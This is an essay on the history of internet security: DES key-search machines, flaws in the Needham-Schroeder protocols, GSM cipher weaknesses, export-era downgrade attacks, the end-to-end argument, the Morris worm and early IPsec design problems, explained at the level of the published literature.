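If the designers of TCP/IP had got past the export rules and built encryption into the protocols in about 1978, they would almost certainly have chosen DES, the only public cipher with the US government's backing. DES lasted about twenty years, but the internet still uses a packet format from that time, so a cipher fixed into the format would have needed to last almost fifty.

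### Searching for a DES key

The government published its proposal for DES on 17 March 1975. In his foreword to *Cracking DES*, Whitfield Diffie (1998) recalled thinking that the cipher might be sound but that its keys were too short. He first estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. He and Martin Hellman soon reduced the estimate to $20 million and a day.

Their attack requires no insight into how DES works. The attacker takes a block of data and its encrypted version, then tries keys until one turns the first into the second. Encrypted packets would have supplied plenty of such pairs, because much of what computers send, such as login prompts and mail headers, is easy to guess. Diffie and Hellman's machine had a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, for a total of 10^12 keys a second. At that rate, testing all 2^56 keys would take about 20 hours,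 and finding the right one would take half that on average.

In August 1976 the National Bureau of Standards, which was responsible for DES, asked engineers from chip and computer companies to assess the idea of a machine that would search all the keys. Its *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) concluded that a machine that could search them all in a day would cost tens of millions of dollars and could not be working before 1990. It also described a slower machine that would cost $13.5 million and take three months. The engineers gave this one a 60 per cent chance of success by 1982.

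Three months to find a key would have been fast enough for a foreign intelligence service with a particular target. Finding the key that a host shared with a key distribution centre would have exposed years of recorded traffic.

Diffie and Hellman wanted keys of 128 to 256 bits. Chip makers replied that DES was already about as complex a design as a single chip could hold, and that a longer key might delay the standard by one or two years. Diffie also suggested that the standard let users encrypt data several times with different keys. Someone at the workshop remarked that users could quickly change their encryption procedures, which would make a key-search machine obsolete.

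| Machine | Cost | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| First rough estimate, 1975 | $650 million | 1 week |
| Million-chip proposal, 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours on average |
| Workshop's slower machine, possible by 1982 | $13.5 million | 6 weeks on average |
| Workshop's million-chip machine, possible by 1990 | $72 million | 10 hours on average |
| Detailed design, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
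| Working machine, 1998 | Under $250,000 | 4.5 days on average |

*Efficient DES Key Search* describes the 1993 design by Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research. He used only mature technology to avoid guessing about the future. Nobody is known to have built it. In 1997 volunteers using ordinary computers across the internet found a DES key in five months, and early the next year another group found one in 39 days.

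The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then paid for a machine built to search for keys. EFF (1998) reported that each of the machine's custom chips held 24 search units, each testing 2.5 million keys a second. According to Rambus, the whole machine tested more than 92 billion keys a second and won a public contest in July 1998 after 56 hours. A full search at that rate would take nine days, so the machine found the right key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

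Some of the earlier predictions about the cost of such machines were less accurate than *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) suggested when it called them "dead-on". Diffie's foreword mentions a 1981 forecast that by 1985 a half-million-dollar machine would find a key every hour. Thirteen years after that date, EFF's machine cost half as much but was about a hundred times slower. The forecasters were right that the key was too short, but they could not predict to within a decade when an ordinary organisation would be able to break it.

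If every internet session had used a fresh DES key, the owner of a machine that took four and a half days to find each key could have read only about 80 sessions a year in 1998. DES would no longer have protected anyone targeted by a determined attacker, but it would still have made mass surveillance very expensive.

### Withdrawing DES

Diffie predicted in 1998 that people would keep using DES for decades because the world had invested so much in DES equipment. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the cipher by NIST (formerly the National Bureau of Standards), describes the American financial industry as almost entirely dependent on it. NIST adopted AES in 2001 and withdrew DES in May 2005, almost seven years after EFF's machine broke it.

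Many banks moved first to triple DES, which runs the cipher three times with two or three different keys. Diffie had suggested something close to this in 1976, and it made trying every key impossible in practice. NIST accepted triple DES for encrypting new data until the end of 2023. A network that had used DES chips from the start could have kept them and encrypted at a third of the speed. The Am9518 chip of 1981 would still have encrypted more than 3 Mbit/s, enough for over 60 ARPANET lines.

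Triple DES still used 64-bit blocks, which limit how much data one key can safely encrypt. After about 2^32 blocks with one key, or 34 gigabytes, some encrypted blocks are likely to repeat and reveal information about the data. A 50 kbit/s ARPANET line would have taken 64 days to carry that much, while a 1 Gbit/s line takes less than five minutes. Faster networks therefore shortened the safe life of each key.

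### Mistakes in the protocols

Weaknesses also turned up in the messages that computers exchange to set up keys. Needham and Schroeder's 1978 key-server protocol was the obvious model for an early secure internet, but Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco explained in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (1981) how someone who had stolen an old session key could defeat it. When a computer in Boston contacts one in Los Angeles, it forwards an encrypted message containing the session key. The message has no date, so the intruder can resend the old one and impersonate the Boston computer.

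The short DES key would have made this flaw much worse. With a machine like EFF's, an intruder could have spent a few days finding the key to one old session and then impersonated Boston until Los Angeles changed its long-term key. Denning and Sacco proposed putting the time in the note to fix the flaw. Kerberos adopted timestamps, which is why its computers' clocks have to agree.

The same 1978 paper contained a second protocol, for public keys, and its flaw took seventeen years to find. Gavin Lowe published it in *An Attack on the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Authentication Protocol* (1995). Suppose Boston contacts a host in Denver, whose owner has a valid key but is dishonest:

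1. Boston sends Denver its name and a secret number, encrypted with Denver's public key.
2. Denver decrypts this message, encrypts it again with Los Angeles's public key and sends it to Los Angeles.
3. Los Angeles replies with Boston's number and a secret number of its own, encrypted with Boston's public key. Denver cannot read the reply, but passes it to Boston.
4. Boston assumes that the reply came from Denver, decrypts it, and sends Los Angeles's number back to Denver.
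5. Denver forwards the number to Los Angeles, which now believes it is talking to Boston.

Los Angeles can prevent the attack by including its own name in its reply, since Boston would then notice that the reply had not come from Denver. The fix is small, but researchers who analysed the protocol with formal logic in the late 1980s did not see the need for it. The attack also requires a dishonest member with a valid key, which was a much smaller worry on the ARPANET in 1978 than on the internet in 1995.

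Both corrections change the contents of a message, so a corrected host may be unable to communicate with an uncorrected one. Designers in 1978 could not have known which messages would prove faulty, but they could have put a version number in each message so that hosts could distinguish the old format from the new.

### Encryption in GSM phones

Digital mobile telephony shows what happened to a large public network that did have encryption from its launch. GSM, the European standard that spread to most of the world, began commercial service in Finland in 1991. Each phone has a card containing a secret key that it shares with the subscriber's operator, much as a host shares a key with a key distribution centre. The phone and the network use this secret key to create a temporary key, which encrypts the call only between the phone and the nearest radio mast, so the operator can still listen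 to it.

The main GSM cipher, A5/1, generates a stream of bits from three registers totalling 64 bits and combines it with the digitised speech. Its key is also 64 bits long, though early networks fixed ten of those bits at zero. The designers kept the cipher secret, but an outline leaked in 1994, and researchers worked out the full design from a phone in 1999. Within a year, Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner showed that a PC could find a key in seconds or minutes after extensive preparatory computation. In December 2009 Karsten Nohl announced that volunteers had done such computation and produced about two terabytes of tables that anyone could use.

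By then GSM had more than three billion connections. A stronger cipher, A5/3, had existed since 2002, but few operators had switched to it, even though people replaced their phones every few years and each operator controlled its own network. Replacing DES on an internet with thousands of independent owners would probably have taken even longer.

GSM's encryption was still useful. Anyone with a cheap radio scanner could listen to calls on the analogue phones that came before it. A5/1 stopped that kind of eavesdropping for nearly two decades, until the tables for breaking it and affordable radio equipment became available.

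GSM also had a deliberately weaker cipher for export, A5/2, and phones used the same temporary key for it as for A5/1. In 2003 Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed that a phone's support for A5/2 made A5/1 less safe. An attacker with a fake radio mast could make a phone use A5/2, find the key in less than a second, and use it to decrypt a conversation protected by A5/1.

A similar weakness affected GEA-1, a cipher for GSM's data service. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, by Christof Beierle, Patrick Derbez and colleagues (2021), shows that its 64-bit key gives only about as much protection as a 40-bit key. The cipher has three registers, and the setup procedure can put two of them into only 2^40 combined starting states, so an attacker can deal with the third separately. At the rate of EFF's 1998 machine, trying 2^40 possibilities takes 12 seconds.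 The researchers tried a million random designs of the same kind and found none nearly so weak, which is strong evidence that somebody limited GEA-1's strength on purpose. The European standards body responsible for the cipher acknowledged that export rules had restricted it.

The standard had prohibited GEA-1 in new phones from 2013, but the researchers found it in models released as late as 2018. The cipher's design was also secret, so outsiders could not examine it for more than twenty years. DES was at least public, so critics could warn about its short key before it became a standard.

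### Algorithm agility and its cost

Algorithm agility is the ability to replace one cipher with another. In its simplest form, each message includes a number that identifies the cipher the sender used. A host that supports several ciphers can then switch to a new one without changing the packet format. The key identifier in the NSA's SP3 packets served much the same purpose.

Being able to change ciphers also requires room for larger keys. A modern elliptic-curve public key, the type most web connections have used, can be 32 bytes long. A public key for ML-KEM, a newer method, is 1,184 bytes in a common version. Every internet host has to accept packets of 576 bytes, and this key would need at least three packets of that size. A 1978 header with a fixed field for a 664-bit RSA key would have been too small for a longer RSA key or an ML-KEM key.

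The greatest difficulty is choosing a cipher safely. Two hosts that have never communicated must agree on one before they have a shared key, so their first messages are open to tampering. In a downgrade attack, an intruder deletes the strong ciphers from the list that one host offers, leaving only a weak one.

Two attacks in 2015 exploited the weak options that export rules had forced into web encryption in the 1990s. In one, FREAK, the attacker altered a browser's opening message to request an export-grade RSA key of 512 bits. The server supplied one, and a bug made many browsers accept it although they had not asked for it. The attacker could factor the key in about half a day with $100 worth of rented computing, and many servers reused the same key for long periods. Scans found that about a quarter of encrypted web servers still supported these keys.

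Logjam attacked Diffie and Hellman's key exchange in a similar way, and required no bug in the browser. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the choice of cipher, so the browser could not tell if an intruder had changed it. Most vulnerable servers used the same few 512-bit primes. David Adrian and colleagues (2015) reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after about a week of preparation for one prime, they could break individual connections in roughly a minute.

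The export limits mostly ended in January 2000, but code written to comply with them remained in use for another fifteen years. Agility, the ability to switch ciphers, therefore works only if people also remove old ones. After agreeing on a cipher, hosts must also check that they both saw the same opening messages, using a calculation that an intruder cannot forge. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of web encryption, includes this check and has no export ciphers.

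In the 1980s, a key distribution centre could have avoided much of this problem by choosing the cipher itself and including the choice in the encrypted message that delivered the session key. Nobody without a host's long-term key could have changed that choice. But the centre's operator would have needed to keep its list of ciphers current, and hosts would eventually have needed a new cipher for their long-term keys too.

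### Replacing today's public-key methods

Public-key cryptography has aged too. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie and Hellman's method, and making the keys moderately longer would not help much. NIST published the first replacements in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US government has moved its deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030.

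AI has made the change more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought the replacement of their own cryptography forward to the first half of 2027.

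Neither company has named the affected algorithms or published its methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency, confirming that the discovery is new and valid. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outside guesses, several of which point to P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. One specialist inferred this from the list of algorithms in an NSA advisory. But *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) notes that the NSA already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys in earlier guidance, so the list is weak evidence of a new attack.

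The replacements are also under attack. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that this attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations against the current standards, vastly more than earlier attacks need. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards, but CIRG recommended combining methods based on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace each method quickly.

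Replacement takes so long, Hurst explains, partly because changing the algorithm that checks software updates means replacing the circuit board in some devices. Certificates add to the delay because a computer that trusts a new certificate issuer remains vulnerable for as long as it also trusts an old one whose signatures an attacker can forge. A GSM phone with A5/3 was similarly vulnerable while it still accepted A5/2. New encryption also cannot protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

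### An early cipher compared with none

An internet with DES from 1978 would have been seriously vulnerable to wealthy governments from perhaps the early 1980s, and to much smaller organisations from 1998. Between those dates, most eavesdroppers had far fewer resources. In February 1994 the response centre CERT warned that intruders had collected passwords and other access details for tens of thousands of systems by listening to network traffic. The intruders used simple programs that recorded unencrypted logins. Even a 56-bit cipher would have stopped them if the logins had used it and the intruders had not already taken over the computer at either end.

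The main argument against an early cipher is that people would have trusted it for too long. DES in banking and A5/1 in phones give this argument some support. A bank or a dissident may send secrets over a line they wrongly believe is secure, when they would have kept them off a line they knew was unprotected. But most people on the real internet sent their passwords and mail unencrypted anyway, so false confidence would have done them little additional harm.

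Replacing a fixed cipher would have been difficult, but so was adding encryption to an internet that had none. Both require changing the software at each end, and updated hosts have to work with those that haven't been updated. The early cipher would have left people in some places with expensive old equipment, but they would also have had working keys and years of experience managing them.

An early cipher would therefore probably have been better than none, even with DES's short key. The design would have been much better with a number identifying the cipher, a version number and variable-length fields, all of which were feasible in 1978. Someone would still have needed the authority to switch off old ciphers. ARPA had that authority over the hosts in 1983, but no single organisation had it over the internet in 1998.

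## Protection inside the network or at its endpoints

If encryption had been built into the internet in 1978, the packet switches could have encrypted everything they carried, or the hosts could have encrypted their own traffic. Limited computing speed favoured the hosts, because a switch handled the packets of many hosts at once. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark of MIT gave another reason to encrypt at the hosts, one that would hold even if encryption took no time.

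### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) starts with a program that copies a file from a disk on one computer to a disk on another. The network may lose or damage a packet. The first disk may also return the wrong data, a software error may corrupt the data during copying, or either computer may crash halfway through. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers, so the copying program needs its own check. When the copy is complete, the receiving computer reads the file back from its disk, calculates a checksum and sends it to the first computer. If this checksum differs from that of the original file, the program starts again. With this check, the copy will eventually be right whether or not the network is reliable.

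The general argument is that if a function needs information held by the programs at the endpoints, the network cannot perform it completely on its own. A partial version in the network may still improve performance. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete 37 per cent of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets only about once in 23,000 attempts. Resending lost packets one by one is therefore worthwhile, but the network does not have to be perfect.

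Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at MIT in which programmers relied on the network instead. The gateways between several local networks checked every packet as it arrived from the previous gateway, so the programmers assumed their data was safe. But nothing protected the data while it was stored in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million it handled, gradually corrupting the source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

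The end-to-end argument appeared in writing too late to have guided the design of TCP/IP. Saltzer (1980) wrote in an April draft, *End-to-End arguments in system design*, that people had used such arguments for many years without recognising them explicitly. The 1984 paper is better evidence of how the designers tended to think than of a rule they followed.

### Who should encrypt

Saltzer and colleagues give three reasons why a program should not rely on the network for encryption. First, users would have to trust the network's operators with the keys. Second, the data would be readable from the moment the network decrypted it until it reached the right program. When the military used BBN's encryption devices, it needed guards and locked doors to protect data at this stage. Third, the program would still have to check who had sent the message. A network might confirm that a packet came from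 a certain host in Boston, but a mail program needs to know which of that host's users wrote the message. A program that does its own encryption can solve all three problems.

For these reasons, encryption by the network is incomplete, but it is still useful. Encrypting the lines between switches would have stopped someone from tapping those lines, though it would not have protected a victim from an intruder on the same Ethernet.

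The paper also allows for one case in which the network should encrypt everything. A faulty or malicious program may send out secrets, and encryption that the program controls cannot prevent this. Saltzer and colleagues thought a simple system would be enough, with all hosts sharing one key that changed often. Preventing leaks was a major concern for the military, whose devices encrypted every packet a host sent. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* (2002), sensibly concludes that where to encrypt depends on who is responsible for keeping the secret. An army that buys ordinary commercial computers, for example, may not trust them to keep its secrets.

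The end-to-end argument explains why the internet's switches had no encryption, but not why the internet as a whole had none, though people sometimes use it that way. Reliable delivery is also a job for the endpoints, and the designers put it in TCP, which ran on the hosts, so that programmers could use it without writing it themselves. They could have handled encryption in the same way, as the internet's engineers later tried to do for IPv6, a new version of IP. Reed says he tried to get encryption into TCP, which would have been consistent with the end-to-end argument he later helped to write.

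Strictly speaking, TCP is not the endpoint either, since data can still be corrupted between TCP and the program that uses it. Moors points out that programmers accept TCP's checks anyway, because they trust their own computers to move data without damaging it. By the same reasoning, most of them could have let TCP encrypt their data.

### Clark's ranked goals

Clark took over responsibility for the architecture of TCP/IP in 1981. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, wrote that its main purpose was to connect existing networks. Below this came seven goals, in order of importance:

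1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It works with many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a host takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources that people use.

Clark warned that ordering the goals differently would have produced an entirely different network. Accountability came last because an army at war cares more about getting equipment into use than about recording who used it. Designers of a commercial network would have put it near the top. Accountability meant measuring use, as a telephone company does for its bills, not catching attackers. But an operator who can measure how much each customer sends can also more easily find the source of a flood of traffic.

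Security is not on the list. When Clark added comments to the paper in 2013, he noticed that it never used the word "security", and found this "somewhat odd". Even the discussion of failures contains no hint that somebody might cause them on purpose. In about 2008, Clark had put security at the top of a list of requirements for a new internet.

In *SoK*, a survey of how protocol designs lead to insecure systems, Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues (2016) also point to the missing word. They class the protocols of roughly 1960 to 1988 as ones whose designers expected no attackers or only very weak ones. That is too simple for the internet as a whole, since Stephen Kent and others were building encryption devices for the Defense Department throughout the design years. But Clark's list suggests that this work had little influence on the research network's priorities. The list is weaker evidence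 for the 1970s than for 1988, and Clark himself found it difficult to reconstruct the designers' thinking.

The designers' top goal was to keep connections alive when a router failed, and this probably affected security more than the absence of a security goal did. To achieve it, they kept all the essential information about each connection in the two hosts. Clark calls this "fate-sharing", because the information disappears only if the host does. Routers could then forward each packet without remembering any earlier ones. But a router with no memory of a connection has little chance of noticing that a host is breaking the rules. Clark wrote in 2013 that the architecture had no approach to misbehaving hosts. In 1988 the designers saw the problem coming, but "had no view as to how to think about it".

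### Attacks that the victim cannot stop

Two hosts that trust each other can keep their data secret and detect any changes to it, whatever happens in the network between them. Clark and Blumenthal, in *The end-to-end argument and application design* (2011), note that these protections do not help against flooding or attacks on the systems that control the network, which only the network can stop.

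An attacker who takes over 100 home computers with 28.8 kbit/s modems could make them send a host 2.88 Mbit/s of packets. If the host has a 1.5 Mbit/s line and its users normally send it 0.5 Mbit/s, the router at the far end of the line receives 3.38 Mbit/s. The router has to discard more than half of that, and it can't distinguish the users' packets from the attacker's. The host can check every packet that reaches it and reject the attacker's, but it can't recover the users' packets that the router discarded, so someone has to block the flood before it reaches the line.

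According to Bellovin's *Internet Security*, a set of slides written after the Slammer worm of 2003, network operators at the time most often responded to an attack by discarding all traffic to the victim. This protected the other customers but took the victim offline, as the attacker wanted.

Encryption with suitable keys prevents only some uses of spoofing. An attacker can still send queries to Domain Name System servers with the victim's address as the source. The servers then send the victim their answers, which are usually longer than the queries. The victim's keys can't prevent this, because the victim takes no part in the exchange until the answers arrive. The attacker's network could stop the queries with source address validation.

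Attacks on routing are similar. Routers tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and a router that gives out false information can attract traffic meant for someone else. Encryption prevents the attacker from reading this traffic but not from discarding it. The sender usually can't choose another route. Saltzer and his co-authors once favoured letting the sending host choose the whole route, but Moors reports that this had generally fallen out of favour by 2002. Moors concludes that neither routing nor congestion control is well suited to the endpoints, and calls it naive to expect hosts on a commercial network to slow down for the benefit of others.

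None of this refutes the end-to-end argument as its supporters understand it. Blumenthal and Clark write in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (2001) that the argument does not apply if only the network can meet a requirement. That is logically sound, but it makes the argument less useful as a guide to design. The argument gave engineers a good reason to leave functions out of the network but did not help them recognise the few that had to go in.

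### When the endpoints are the problem

The examples in the 1984 paper involve two endpoints whose users want to cooperate. By 2001, Blumenthal and Clark saw less and less reason to expect such cooperation, because the internet's users had become much more numerous and varied. People received unwanted mail, and web pages could install hostile programs on their computers. Blumenthal and Clark wrote that if the endpoints cannot be trusted, making the network more trustworthy seems to require more machinery in the middle of the network.

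Ten years later they suggested replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". On this view, a function belongs wherever the user can trust somebody to perform it properly, which may be on a server. A mail server can often recognise junk mail better than the recipient's computer can, because it sees messages to many people. An instant-messaging service can keep its users from seeing one another's network addresses, so they cannot attack each other directly.

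This works only if users can choose whom to trust. Clark and Blumenthal describe a volunteer in Africa who had no alternative to an unreliable mail server. Its users reinvented the end-to-end check and performed it themselves, numbering each message in the subject line and confirming by return mail which numbers had arrived.

Moving protection to a server also conflicts with encryption. If only the sender and recipient can read a message, the server cannot search it for hostile programs. Letting the server read messages also lets anyone who controls the server read them.

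Clark and Blumenthal consider the most corrosive problem to be that people can no longer trust their own computers. A hostile program can record a password as the user types it, before the computer encrypts it. An intruder who controls a host also controls its keys, and the network will carry the intruder's packets just as it does the owner's.

### The Morris worm

The Morris worm was an attack of this kind. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on the evening of 2 November 1988, when about 60,000 computers were connected to the Internet. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that it reached thousands of them and disrupted work for many days. Spafford calls it a worm because it ran independently, unlike a virus, which attaches itself to another program.

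The worm used faults in programs that came with Berkeley Unix and systems derived from it. *A Report on the Internet Worm*, from that November, explains the attack through sendmail, the mail program. The worm connected to sendmail as if to deliver a letter and switched on a debugging mode. It then gave an instruction to run the letter as a list of commands in place of the recipient's address. These commands created and compiled a program of about 40 lines, which connected back to the attacking computer and fetched two versions of the main worm, one for VAX computers and one for Sun 3 workstations.

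The worm also got in through finger, a service that provided information about a computer's users. Its program copied each request into a fixed amount of memory without checking the length. The worm sent a request that was too long, and the excess overwrote the part of memory that determined which instruction the computer would run next. The computer then ran instructions hidden in the request, which gave the worm control of a command line.

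The worm also guessed passwords. Unix stored passwords in scrambled form in a file that any user could read, so the worm could scramble likely words, including those in its built-in dictionary, and look for matches. Unix's slow version of DES was supposed to make this impractical, but Morris had included a faster version in the worm. With a user's password, the worm could try to log in to that person's accounts on other computers. Some computers let a user in from another machine without a password.

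Encrypting and authenticating packets would not have stopped the worm. Sendmail and finger had to accept connections from strangers, so the worm could have sent the same harmful commands over an encrypted connection between hosts with valid keys. A check for false source addresses would have found none, because the worm had to use real addresses for each new victim to connect back to the computer that attacked it.

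Other parts of a hypothetical secure internet might have slowed it down. A login system like Kerberos, which kept its keys on a guarded server, would have made the passwords harder to collect. Limits on which hosts could communicate, like those in the military's BCR system, would have cut off some routes, but a network for exchanging mail has to allow many connections. If each host had been allowed to contact 20 others, and few of those permissions had overlapped, four steps would still have been enough to reach 160,000 hosts.

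Correcting the faulty programs was the more direct remedy. Bellovin cites a National Research Council study that found 85 per cent of the advisories CERT had issued by 1998 described problems that cryptography could not fix. Most of these problems came from programming errors or badly configured systems. The figure is based on the number of warnings rather than the damage, so it probably understates the value of encryption. CERT's 1994 warning about stolen passwords counted as one advisory, although it concerned tens of thousands of systems. Still, a network with perfect encryption from the start would have needed most of the same repairs to its hosts.

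Firewalls, which block suspicious traffic at the edge of an organisation's network, became a common way to protect hosts with faulty software. Bellovin calls them "the network response to the host security problem". In 1988 a firewall could have blocked the finger service, but the worm could still have entered through the mail server. Firewalls also fail when people carry infected laptops past them or connect to the office from a home computer.

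### A minimal network and its missing owners

David Rosenthal argues in *Nobody cared about security* that keeping security out of the packet network made it easier to add later. He also thinks the ARPANET might never have worked well enough to become the internet if its packet layer had been much more complicated. For example, junk e-mail began to spread in 1994, and by April 1995 engineers had published methods for users to prove their identity to mail servers. These changes affected only mail programs, and people could install them one at a time and fix faults as they appeared. Netscape could likewise encrypt web connections without asking every network operator to replace its routers.

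These examples do show that protection at the endpoints can develop quickly. But the mail example is weaker than it looks, because publishing a method did not solve the problem. A spammer can run a mail server and log in to it legitimately, and in 2001 Blumenthal and Clark still cited spam as an unsolved problem.

Leaving security to each program also meant that some programs had none. TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol from 1981, has no encryption and does not check who is asking for a file. Many devices use it to fetch the software they need to start. Fiebig and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found more than 600,000 TFTP servers open to the public. If the designers had put encryption and authentication into software that every host ran, TFTP could have used it too. The switches would have stayed just as simple, so Rosenthal's point about complexity applies to encryption in the switches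 but not in the hosts.

No single program can fix flooding or false routes. The operator whose customers send a flood often suffers little from it, while the victim has no authority over that operator. Clark noticed in 2013 that the internet also lacks a general way to report faults, and that it recovers from many of them so well that people see only poor performance. It was unclear who should receive such a report, since an ordinary user could do nothing with it and the architecture made no one else responsible.

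Putting more functions inside the network might have filled this gap, though with drawbacks. In 1988 Clark suggested that future routers could keep a temporary record of each "flow", a series of packets from one source to one destination. The hosts would renew the record regularly, so a router could lose it in a crash without breaking the connection. Clark wanted these records for managing resources and accounting for their use, but they might also have helped operators identify and limit a host that was sending too much. The idea was still only a subject for research ten years after the packet format had been settled.

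Giving network operators more power to block harmful traffic would also have given them more power over other traffic. Blumenthal and Clark point out that equipment on a customer's line can be used for wiretapping and censorship as well as protection. Bellovin says security enforced by internet providers won't work, because it would hold back innovation and require long lists of rules. These objections apply mainly to deciding which programs and messages are acceptable. They apply much less to checking whether a packet's source address is plausible, which an operator can do without reading the contents or remembering earlier packets.

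## The IPsec requirement in IPv6

In the 1990s the internet's engineers got a second chance, after the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP in 1983, to put encryption into software that every host would run. The IETF expected the existing version of IP, IPv4, to run out of its roughly 4.3 billion addresses, so it designed a replacement, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses instead of 32-bit ones. Every host and router needed new software to use IPv6, and the designers required all those that used it to support IPsec, the standard for protecting individual packets.

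The IPsec requirement in IPv6 is the closest thing we have to an experiment on building encryption into the internet's core protocols. The requirement lasted about fifteen years, until 2011, and did not make encrypted packets normal.

### How IPsec protects a packet

Before two hosts can use IPsec, they need a security association, a record both hosts keep of the cipher, the keys and their expiry date. *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (Atkinson, 1996), a draft of the standard, explains that each association covers only one direction, so a conversation needs two. The receiver normally gives each association a number, the security parameters index, which does the same job as the key identifier in the NSA's SP3 packets.

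Keromytis, Ioannidis and Smith (1997), in *Implementing IPsec*, describe how their software for several versions of Unix used these records. Suppose a host in Boston is sending a packet to a host in Los Angeles:

1. Boston's IPsec software looks for the packet in a table of rules. A rule can cover all traffic to Los Angeles or only one kind, such as mail.
2. The rule points to a security association. If there isn't one yet, the software can ask a separate key exchange program to set one up.
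3. The software protects the packet with the association's key and adds the index, which stays unencrypted.
4. Routers forward the packet as usual.
5. Los Angeles uses the index and the destination address to find the right key, then checks or decrypts the packet. It discards the packet if the protection is weaker than its own rules demand.

IPsec offers two kinds of protection. The authentication header (AH) contains a check value that exposes forged and altered packets but leaves the data readable. The sender calculates this value from the addresses and the data, but leaves out fields that routers must change on the way, such as the number of hops remaining. The encapsulating security payload (ESP) encrypts the data. In the 1995 version, AH handled the check for tampering, so a user who wanted both secrecy and that check had to use AH and ESP together.

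Either can work in two modes. In transport mode, the original IP header stays at the front and IPsec protects what follows it, which suits two hosts that both have the software. In tunnel mode, IPsec puts the whole packet inside a new one, as SP3 could. If two offices each have a gateway that does this, they can use the internet as if it were a private line, an arrangement called a virtual private network (VPN).

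### What the first version got wrong

The designers of IPsec knew SP3 well, and also swIPe, a simpler system that John Ioannidis and Matt Blaze had built in 1993. SwIPe numbered its packets so that a receiver could recognise a replayed one. When the IETF's working group discussed whether IPsec should do the same, Blaze was in favour. Steven Bellovin was against it, arguing that hosts already had to cope with duplicates because IP sometimes delivers a packet twice. The group left the numbers out, but Bellovin later argued for putting them back.

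He had overlooked the difference between an accidental duplicate and a deliberate one. Suppose a program in Los Angeles receives some encrypted packets and then finishes. Another user of the same computer then starts a program that takes over its port number, which the computer uses to decide where to deliver incoming data. If that user has recorded the packets and sends them again, the computer will decrypt them again and deliver the contents to that user.

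The first version of IPsec also let users encrypt without AH, which was more dangerous. Bellovin had heard a rumour that the NSA could break cipher block chaining, the usual way of applying DES to a long message. He thought the rumour was obviously wrong, but looked into it anyway and discovered how dangerous encrypting without AH was.

### The cut-and-paste attack

DES encrypts eight bytes at a time. If it encrypted each block separately, identical message blocks would produce identical encrypted blocks, and an eavesdropper could spot the repetitions. With cipher block chaining, the sender combines each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. In symbols, C_i = K[P_i ⊕ C_{i−1}], where P_i is a block of the message, C_i is its encrypted version, K[...] means encryption with the key, and ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The receiver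 reverses this with P_i = K⁻¹[C_i] ⊕ C_{i−1}.

The second formula contains only two neighbouring encrypted blocks. An attacker can therefore cut a run of blocks out of one packet and paste it into another encrypted with the same key, and only the first block after the join will decrypt to nonsense.

Bellovin (1996), in *Problem Areas for the IP Security Protocols*, showed how to read somebody else's data this way. Suppose Boston and Los Angeles encrypt all their traffic with one key and do not use AH. The attacker has an ordinary account on each host and can record and send packets on the network between them:

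1. A victim in Boston sends a private message to Los Angeles, and the attacker records the encrypted packet.
2. The attacker sends a packet from Boston to a program of their own in Los Angeles, and records that too.
3. The attacker keeps the beginning of the second packet, which contains the encrypted port number of the attacker's program, and replaces the rest with the victim's encrypted data.
4. Los Angeles receives this combined packet, decrypts it with the correct key, and gives the victim's message to the attacker's program.

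The attacker never learns the key. The packet's ordinary checksum is only a small obstacle, because an IPv4 sender can turn it off for some kinds of traffic and an IPv6 attacker needs about 65,000 attempts on average to match it by chance. The attacker can also join the pieces in the opposite order to insert a command into the victim's session, such as one that deletes the victim's files.

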